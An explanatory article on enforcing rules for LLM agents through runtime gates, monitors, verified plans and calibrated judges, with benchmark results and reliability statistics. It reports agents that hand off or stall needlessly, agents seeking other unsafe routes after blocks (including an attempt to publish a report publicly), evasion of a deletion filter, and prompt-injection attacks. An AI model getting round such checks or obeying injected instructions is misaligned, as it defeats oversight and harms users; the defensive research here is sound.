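A user's confirmation also counts only once. In one airline conversation, the customer agreed to a booking, but the tool call failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking again, and the gate blocked the second attempt. The agent then transferred the customer to a human, although asking for a second confirmation would have been enough.

False information can still enter the record through sources the gate trusts. An attacker could send the user a small payment and then appear in the account's history as a known contact. AgentDojo's attackers can't create new transactions, so the benchmark doesn't test this. The gate also checks only roughly whether the user asked for a payment. In 8 of the 288 banking runs, the agent made a payment that the attacker had requested, and the recipient was already in the payment history.

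Restricting the agent to recipients and addresses that the user has named can also block legitimate work. Without any attack, the gate reduced task success from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking and from 90.5% to 14.3% in Slack. Slack users often ask the agent to follow a link or write to a channel that it must find in messages, and the gate can't distinguish these links and channels from ones an attacker supplied.

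### When blocking calls raises task success

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

*Results for gemma-4-26B, from NOMOS. The hand-written rules served as the measure of violations.*

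These rates depend on how the experimenters read the rule about confirmation. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the gate reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%. More than half of the remaining retail violations were of two rules that the compiler had never encoded, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself.

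The gate adds little time. Each check takes about three microseconds, and the average airline conversation lasted 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it. When a language model checked the calls instead, the average rose to 37.1 seconds.

Blocking calls can raise task success because many violations are silent errors. If an airline tool cancels an ineligible booking, it still reports success, so the agent sees no problem, and the task fails because the database is wrong. A gate makes the error visible, which gives the agent a reason to reconsider. According to *NOMOS*, four gates hand-written by Reddy and colleagues raised gpt-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

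In retail, agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the compiled gate, though the difference could be due to chance. Many retail violations leave the database correct, as when the agent makes two requested changes after a single "yes". Without the gate, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs contained a violation.

Some of the airline gain also comes from tasks that require no change to the database. With Llama-3.3-70B, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. But the agent made only 28 database-changing calls across those 250 runs, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change and would also have occurred with a gate that blocked every change.

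### Agent-C: rules about the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks calls while the model is generating them. Its rule language has terms such as "before", "after" and "for all". Under one retail rule, the agent can open an order only if an earlier call identified the user and that user owns the order.

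Rules can also query the tools' data directly, through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. A basic-economy rule could check the cabin even if the agent had never looked up the reservation. This assumes that no other program changes the data between the check and the tool call.

After the model writes a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, then checks whether the run can still continue without breaking a rule. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call. With an open model, Agent-C can back up to the start of the call and generate a different one. With a commercial model, it must resubmit the whole prompt. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, backing up used 40% fewer output tokens than resubmitting, and task success was 42.1%,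 compared with 36.5% for resubmitting.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record obeys the rules, it will still obey them after any call that Agent-C allows. The guarantee is weaker for obligations such as "close every file you open", because the agent can stop before closing a file. Agent-C then ends the run with an error, and the theorem about complete runs covers only those that end normally.

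Agent-C's record of the user's approval is also less reliable than the one in *NOMOS*. In the experiments, the agent records approval by calling an extra tool, `action_confirmed`. A rule that requires this call before a change would be satisfied even if the model made the call without asking the user.

With Qwen3-32B, the average time per ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated natural-language rules into Agent-C's rule language. It added some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B achieved the same results on the ordinary retail tasks with these rules as with the hand-written ones.

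### FORGE: rules about where data came from

Whether a tool call is dangerous can depend on what led to it. An agent may email a summary of a public document to an outsider, but it should not do so after reading a secret file and a document that contains an attacker's instructions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that enforces such rules. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph that links each event to the later events it may have influenced.

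Engineers write the rules in Datalog, a database language that can follow chains of links of any length. The email rule is

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The rule blocks an action if it sends information outside the organisation, may have been influenced by untrusted input, and may carry secret data. Two further rules pass each label along the links between events, so any event that depends on a tainted event is also labelled "tainted".

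The graph can span several agents. If one agent approves an action but its approval never reaches a second agent, the second agent's action isn't linked to that approval, even if the approval appears earlier in the log.

FORGE treats everything in a model's context as something that may have influenced what it writes next. Once an agent has read both a secret file and an untrusted document, the email rule therefore blocks every later external email from the same conversation, including unrelated ones. Missing links are more dangerous, because rules can only check influences that are in the graph.

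The guarantee is that an action never takes effect if the rules deny it. It requires FORGE to intercept every relevant action, and the recorded facts to be accurate. The evidence comes from several tests:

- **Leaking secrets:** GPT-4.1-mini sent secret data to an attacker in all five trials when its only protection was a warning in the prompt, and in none with FORGE. It completed the harmless version of the task every time. Average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1, depending on the rules.
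- **Several agents:** In a system of agents that analyses drug safety, FORGE reduced unauthorised FDA accesses from 40 in 15 trials to none. The system still gave the right answer in every trial but took about 20% longer.
- **AgentDojo:** Adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. Without an attack, task success fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.
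- **τ²-Bench:** Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. Median running time rose by less than 7%.

With no leaks in five trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The argument for FORGE on that task therefore depends mainly on the rule and its two assumptions.

### Soteria: a plan checked before the first call

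The gates described so far check one call at a time, so an agent may get halfway through a task that it can't finish without breaking a rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) has the model first write a plan as a small program with branches, such as "if the customer booked within 24 hours, cancel; otherwise refuse".

The rules are logical formulas about the record of tool calls. One of them requires that before any cancellation, the agent must have checked that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. A program verifier called Dafny tries to prove three things about the plan:

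- every call meets its tool's requirements
- the plan can't get stuck
- every path through the plan obeys the rules.

If a plan cancels a booking without checking for flights already taken, the proof fails, and the model has up to eight more attempts to repair the plan. The proof depends on engineers having described the tools' behaviour correctly.

The model may depart from its plan, and some plans never pass, so a monitor also checks each call against the same formulas. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the remaining steps of the plan for a permitted way to continue. If it finds none there, it has to work out its own.

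| System, model and tasks | Tasks with a violation, before → after | Tasks completed without a violation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, retail | 62.3% → 0% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, airline | 64.7% → 0% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% → 0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 36.0% → 0% | 34.0% → 60.0% |
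| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 18.0% → 0% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 12.3% → 0% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 44.2% → 0% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

*Results from Kamath and colleagues and He and colleagues. The studies used different rules and versions of the benchmark, so their rates are not directly comparable.*

The monitor reduced the violations to zero. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22.

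The plans probably account for much of the gain in completed tasks. Without Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% when it had a plan.

Two results are less favourable for Soteria. On the file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without Soteria, including tasks completed with violations, but only 18.6% with it, so Soteria made the agent less useful. He et al. also ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, allowing three attempts to repair each plan. Soteria averaged 50.8%, barely ahead of the 48.0% for AgentSpec, a simpler monitor without plans.

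Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model. It raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from about 32 to 80 cents. The monitor itself added almost no overhead.

### Zero violations of which rules?

He and colleagues count violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor must score zero. That score shows that the software works, but it doesn't test whether the formulas match the airline's rules. He and colleagues also corrected and added some formulas while auditing the results.

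Their basic-economy formula improves on the one in *NOMOS* by requiring the agent to have looked up the reservation and by permitting cabin upgrades. It allows a change if the booking is not basic economy or if the new cabin differs from the old one. As printed, however, it never compares the flights, so it would allow an agent to upgrade the cabin and switch to different flights in a single call.

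Other gaps involve several calls. The airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings, and He and colleagues describe an unguarded agent that upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the airline's rules don't permit. Yet their printed formulas would allow it if the agent checked that no flight had been taken and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

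The 24 airline formulas also omit the rule that the customer must confirm each change, perhaps because a customer's "yes" is not a tool call. An agent could therefore break this rule in every conversation and still score zero violations under Soteria. The rule accounted for 61% of the airline calls that the gate in *NOMOS* blocked.

Measuring violations with rules separate from the gate's, as *NOMOS* does, makes the test more demanding, and the gate did not reach zero violations there. But both sets of rules can contain the same mistake, as they did for cabin upgrades. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. The first check would have found the missing confirmation rule, and the second should have found the ban on cabin upgrades.

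### Actions that bypass the gate

Even a perfect rule applies only to actions the gate can recognise. Recognising actions is fairly easy for an airline agent with a dozen specialised tools, but much harder for an agent that can run commands on a computer, because that one tool can do almost anything.

One of Soteria's rules for such agents forbids destructive deletion. As printed, it blocks commands that contain "rm -rf" or one of three similar strings. The command "rm -r -f reports" deletes the same folder as "rm -rf reports" but contains none of the four strings. An agent could also write a short program to delete the folder and then run it, so that the command would contain only the program's name.

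The operating system is a better place to enforce such a rule, because every program has to go through it to delete a file or open a network connection. In its developers' own comparison, ActPlane, which enforces rules at that level, detected 77.2% of violations, while systems that checked tool calls detected 34% to 40%. But operating-system checks suit some rules poorly. A request to change a basic-economy flight may be indistinguishable at that level from any other message to the airline's server, whereas a gate on the tool call can read the reservation number and look up the cabin.

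## Three rules for an email and payments assistant

A gate can enforce a rule about basic-economy flights because the cabin is a fact it can look up. Other rules depend on what a piece of text means. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, compares the two using an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user under three rules:

- **Personal data:** never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list.
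- **Transfer cap:** never transfer more than a fixed total to one recipient in a day.
- **Revocation:** send nothing after the user revokes access.

A gate can enforce the transfer cap and the revocation rule exactly. The personal-data rule requires a judgement about each email, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

### Rules that need only a record

For revocation, the gate stores only whether the user has revoked access, and it blocks every email once they have. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file works the same way.

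For the transfer cap, the gate needs only the running total for each recipient and day. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could choose the date could start a new total at any time.

Software can also check rules like these for mistakes, such as a rule that could never block anything. Ray proves that a program can always detect this mistake in caps and revocation rules. The program needs to track only one recipient, because the totals don't affect each other, and it can treat all totals above the cap as the same. But if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, and may test whether a counter is zero, no program can detect the mistake in every rule. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the check is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

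For the personal-data rule, the gate can check whether the recipient is on the approved list, but the tool call doesn't record whether the email contains personal data. A pattern can find a phone number, but it would miss a sentence like "the tenant in flat 4 is back in hospital".

Engineers could avoid the judgement by forbidding all email to unapproved recipients. As Schneider points out, enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but it may forbid acceptable behaviour, and the strictest rule forbids everything. A ban on unapproved recipients might suit an assistant that writes only to colleagues, but not one that answers enquiries from the public.

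Many rules that people write for agents have no ready-made check. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied instruction files for the coding agent Claude Code from 481 public repositories. Only about 4–16% of the security rules in them matched a control built into the product, depending on how close the match had to be. A built-in control can enforce "never run npm publish" by blocking the command, which publishes software, but it can't enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because that requires judging what counts as a secret. The share of rules that code could check is higher than 4–16%, since Yan counted a rule as unmatched if it needed a custom script.

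### What a gate can enforce

Ray's main theorem is about gates that decide on each action before it takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. To enforce a rule, a gate must have two properties:

- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go ahead never break the rule.
- **Transparency:** if everything the agent proposes obeys the rule, the gate changes nothing.

Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound for any of the assistant's three rules, and a gate that allows everything is transparent.

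The theorem states that a gate can have both properties if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise the permitted histories. A permitted history is a sequence of past actions that the agent could still continue without breaking the rule. (The theorem leaves out rules that no behaviour could satisfy.)

If a rule meets these conditions, the gate is simple to build. It checks the history that each proposed action would produce and blocks the action if that history isn't permitted. The agent can't break a safety property without producing a forbidden history, so the gate is sound. A compliant agent never proposes an action that would produce one, so the gate is also transparent.

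To see why the rule must be a safety property, suppose it isn't. Then some endless run breaks the rule even though the agent could still have complied after any finite number of steps. At each step of that run, the actions so far, including the proposed one, could begin a compliant run, so a transparent gate must allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows the whole endless run, which breaks the rule, so it is not sound.

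A sound and transparent gate must also be able to recognise permitted histories, because if engineers replay a history through it, it allows every action exactly when the history is permitted. Ray shows that these limits still apply if the gate makes random choices or substitutes a different action.

The theorem assumes that the gate's information is correct. A single email is enough to break the personal-data rule, so a gate with a perfect detector of personal data could enforce that rule too. The obstacle is that real detectors make mistakes.

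The theorem also covers only the agent's own actions, so it doesn't apply to deadlines such as the 30-day limit for paying invoices. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a waiting limit counted in program steps instead of seconds, because stopping the program also stops the count.

### Payments that must eventually be confirmed

No such gate can enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed." An assistant that pays and then confirms obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. But another assistant might make the same payment and never confirm it. The gate can't distinguish the two assistants when they pay, and it can't get the money back afterwards. It also can't identify the violation later, because a confirmation might still arrive.

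Engineers can instead enforce a similar safety property, such as "confirm before paying" or "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second rule leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at any time. In a related example from Schneider, a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can still stop working and keep the money.

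Schneider's monitors respond to a violation by stopping the program. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) studied monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For the confirmation rule, the monitor would hold back the payment while letting the program continue as if the payment had gone through. It would release the payment and the confirmation only when the program confirms, so no money would leave the account without a confirmation.

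This works only if the action can be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor can't simulate sending an email and then observe how the program handles the reply, because nobody will reply to an unsent email. Ray's theorem assumes that no action can be delayed like this. If a bank lets engineers queue payments and cancel them later, the edit automaton's method becomes possible again.

Overlapping payments cause a further problem. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always makes the next payment before confirming the previous one. It eventually confirms every payment, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed. A monitor that releases only complete sequences would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a program that opens and closes resources. The monitor could release each payment with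 its own confirmation, but this would change the order of the actions, which their strictest definition of transparency forbids.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Engineers can enforce the personal-data rule with a judge, usually another language model, that scores how likely each email is to break the rule. The gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold. The gate's miss rate is the share of violations it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks.

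Suppose a judge gives four violations scores of 30, 60, 80 and 90, and four compliant emails scores of 5, 10, 40 and 70.

| Threshold | Violations missed | Compliant emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 20 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more legitimate email. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any given miss rate, there is a minimum false-block rate that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can beat.

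More information can improve the trade-off if the judge can use it. Ray showed three judges 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, while the smallest judge gave equal scores in all 123.

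### What calibration certifies

Engineers can calibrate the threshold, which means setting it from examples with known answers. Ray uses a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). To keep the miss rate at or below a target α, the engineers collect n violations and sort them by score. They set the threshold at the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down.

This works if the next violation resembles the examples, in the sense that its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The gate misses it only if its score is below the kth lowest example score, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), and this is no more than α.

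With 17 examples, the method gives these thresholds:

| Target miss rate | 18 × target | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0 | Block everything |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 | Lowest score |
| 20% | 3.6 | 3 | Third-lowest score |

At the 5% target, 17 examples are too few to justify allowing anything. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes (n + 1)α as a budget that must cover the losses on the examples plus the largest possible loss on the new case. With 17 examples, the budget is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, but a miss on the new case would count as a loss of 1. The engineers would need at least 19 examples to bring the budget up to 1.

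Longer tasks need far more violations for calibration, because Ray divides the target by the number of steps to limit the risk over a whole episode. A 5% target over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 violations. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division, so 19 episodes could be enough, but only if future episodes resemble them.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the resulting guarantee is an average over both the calibration examples and the new case, so an unlucky set of examples can produce a threshold with a higher miss rate than the target. The guarantee also doesn't limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it. Manipulated text can raise a judge's miss rate, and calibration on ordinary violations doesn't account for this.

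Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short texts from AgentDojo, made up of 97 users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray used half of the violations for calibration and half for testing, so each half contained only 17 or 18. At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Even an excellent judge's threshold would have done so, because there were too few examples.

At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but wrongly blocked 78.0% of legitimate tasks. With so few examples, the threshold was the lowest score among them, so a single violation that looked harmless could lower it. Some of the attackers' goals probably did look harmless, because the judges saw only the text, not who wrote it. At a 20% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 13.8% of violations, but its true miss rate could have been as high as 26.4%.

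Calibration blocks far fewer legitimate actions when the judge can tell them apart from violations. On a set of 60 tool calls that included clear violations, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and wrongly blocked only 3% of compliant calls.

### More caution is not always safer

Adding a second judge to a gate can block many lawful requests while preventing few wrong approvals. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested judges on 1,215 access requests. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Also requiring a second judge's approval eliminated the wrong approval, but the second judge vetoed 171 lawful requests. The correct answers came from two policy engines, programs that calculate permissions exactly from recorded facts. For requests like these, engineers could use the policy engine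 as the gate and avoid both kinds of error.

A gate can also look safe because its judge isn't working. In another test, Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model to fill in a structured review of each action. Software often couldn't read the answers, and the gate blocked the action whenever that happened. The gate stopped every forbidden action but allowed only 10 of 80 lawful ones. When they forced the model to use the right format, the gate still stopped every forbidden action and allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

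Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge in everyday use. A fast filter checks the coding agent's riskier actions, and a slower check reviews only the ones the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

*The first column covers 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second covers 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.*

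The higher miss rate can be worth accepting because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. On average, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones, while both checks together would block about 40 and miss 1.7. Users who face hundreds of needless interruptions may turn the gate off. But the extra interruptions might be worth accepting if a missed action could delete a company's only copy of its data.

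Human review can be much worse than either option. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated judge blocked 89% of them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

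### A strict gate in 949 episodes

Ray also ran gates around a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo's tasks while attackers planted instructions in the material it read. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and a low threshold, while the lenient gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold.

| | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 of 949 | 0.254 |
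| Lenient gate | 12% | 30 of 949 | 0.243 |
| Strict gate | 78% | 4 of 949 | 0.180 |

The strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but the judge's scores explain only part of that drop, because the gate blocked so many calls. If each attack depended on a single call, blocking calls at random at the same rate in each group of tasks would have left about 14 successful attacks. The lenient gate's improvement could have been due to chance.

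The strict gate's drawback was clearest in 560 episodes of office work in which no attack succeeded even without a gate. There it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. Reddy and colleagues found that exact gates can instead raise task success.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

After a call is blocked, an agent usually tries something else, which may be safer. Claude Code receives the reason for each block and an instruction to look for a safer approach, so it often needs only one retry after a wrong block. The verified plans in He and colleagues' system serve a similar purpose.

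The new attempt may also be worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents have found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. An ordinary failure can have the same effect. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the judge blocked the attempt.

This makes it impossible to predict a gate's results from tests run without the gate. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems, which could be payments assistants A and B. Each makes two proposals, and the first is a violation 20% of the time. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores can't distinguish violations from harmless proposals. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks the first proposal, A's second is still harmless, but B's is a violation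 half the time.

Without a gate, the two assistants produce identical records however long the engineers watch. They behave differently after a proposal is blocked, so the engineers can discover the difference only by blocking one and watching what happens next. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first proposal from both assistants, which wrongly blocks an average of 0.8 compliant proposals. It can then allow A's second proposal but must block B's, which raises the average for B to 1.3.

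Ray looked for this effect by running the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each gate. In 34 combinations, the attack succeeded only without the strict gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. Some of these successes may have been due to chance, because results also varied between runs without a gate. On these combinations, 45 attacks succeeded in the first ungated run and 38 in the second. Repeating the ungated runs several times would show how many differences like these to expect from chance.

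A gate can make better decisions if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a two-step model that Ray analysed, the second attempt was a violation 60% of the time after a blocked proposal with a high risk score, and 2% of the time after one with a low score. The judge gave the second attempt the same score in both cases. With the risk of a violation limited to 5% per episode, the best gate with a memory wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and step number.

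A sound gate enforces the transfer cap and the revocation rule whatever the agent proposes, so an assistant that splits a blocked transfer into smaller ones will still reach the same cap. With the personal-data rule, each new attempt gives the judge another chance to miss a violation. If the judge misses 17% of violations and its errors are independent, at least one of three different violations gets through 43% of the time. Claude Code limits such attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Calibration may not cover the later attempts, since violations that an agent tries after a block can differ from the examples engineers used to set the threshold.

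## Settings where a low violation rate is not enough

People can tolerate an occasional violation of many rules, including some that only a fallible judge can check. They need a guarantee when the violation rate they can tolerate is too low for testing to establish, which is more likely when the harm is irreversible or the agent repeats an action many times. They also need one when attackers or unfamiliar conditions make tests a poor guide to what the agent will do in use. A regulator may also require a developer to show that a limit holds, even if the developer believes the risk is small.

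### How much a clean record proves

Suppose engineers run an agent n times without a violation. If the runs are independent and each has a violation probability of p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a violation. If one run contains a violation, the engineers need about 4.7 million runs in total.

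Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic version of this argument for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. The calculation assumes that every input has the same chance of causing a failure and that the tests reproduce real operating conditions. If the chance varies during a flight, the testers need even more time.

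Repairing each bug as it appears reduces failures too slowly. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, such as an agent that handles a few invoices a day. The airline conversations in *NOMOS* took about 20 seconds each, so 100 copies of an agent could complete three million in about a week. But testing also requires detecting every violation in those runs. A program can do that for a spending cap, but a rule about personal data would need a judge, and any violations the judge missed would make the recorded count too low.

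In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock made the same argument about self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing that self-driving cars match the human injury rate would take only a few million miles without an injury.

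Kalra and Paddock's formula treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) added that the test cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on dry motorways would be weak evidence of safety on icy side streets.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the scientific evidence supports only relatively modest claims. These views are compatible, because a few thousand trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand but almost no evidence that it is below one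 in a billion.

Language model agents raise two further problems. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of such an agent depends on the earlier context, so the steps are not independent trials. Counting a whole run as one trial avoids this. They also note that developers who update or replace the model must estimate its rates again from new runs. Three million clean runs therefore describe only one version of the model, and a new steering vector would also require new runs. By contrast, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to verify a backup again when they change the main controller, because the proof doesn't depend on the main controller.

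### Irreversible harm and many repetitions

A low violation rate is not enough when a single violation could cause serious, irreversible harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, the company has suffered the full loss by the time anyone learns that the agent can make this mistake. A wrong hotel booking doesn't require a guarantee, because someone can cancel it and correct the agent's prompt. Neither does a clumsy email, which can't be unsent but usually does little harm.

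The tolerable violation rate depends on the size of the loss and the number of chances to cause it. Suppose a deletion would cost a company 10 million dollars, and the company could accept an average loss of 1,000 dollars a year from such deletions. It can then tolerate one deletion in 10,000 years. If its agent does 100 tasks a day, that is one deletion in 365 million tasks, and the company would need over a billion trials without a deletion to show that the agent meets this target.

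A tiny rate can produce a large total when an activity is repeated often enough, as with driving. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so a rate of about one death per 92 million miles produced 32,719 deaths in 2013.

Repetition matters much less when the harm from each violation is small and separate from the rest. A shop that ships a million orders can refund the hundred its agent gets wrong, but a single leak of its master password would expose every account.

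### Attackers and unfamiliar conditions

The payments assistant reads invoices from strangers. Suppose a phrase that makes it ignore its limit appears in one ordinary invoice in ten million. Three million test invoices would probably not include it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every invoice they send, and the violation rate for those invoices will be 100%.

An attacker who can retry needs only a phrase that works occasionally. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Retrying doesn't help against the gate on the transfer cap, as long as its records are accurate, because it applies the same check to every attempt.

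Unfamiliar conditions can invalidate both test results and proofs. A proof still has a practical advantage, because engineers must write down its assumptions. They can then widen the model, as with the cart on a wet floor, or check the assumptions while the agent runs. Bensalem and colleagues propose such a check for a care robot. Before the robot acts, software estimates the state of the robot's surroundings and compares that estimate with the conditions for which engineers certified the robot. If the surroundings fall outside those conditions, the software restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

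### A duty to show compliance

Commercial aviation has the strictest target of the settings here. Hobbs and colleagues describe a requirement to control any failure more likely than "extremely improbable" (10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours). By the 3/n rule, a developer would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate by testing alone.

Run-time assurance makes verification easier because the developer analyses the monitor and the backup controller, which can be much simpler than the software they supervise. ASTM F3269 is a standard for using run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. Hobbs and colleagues see this approach as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, but they warn that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

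### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has used the same principle since 2014, before ASTM published its standard. The controller it supervises is a human pilot. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force, that the system predicts the jet's path from GPS and altitude data and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

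Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and then called for a pull-up, and the instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS then recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

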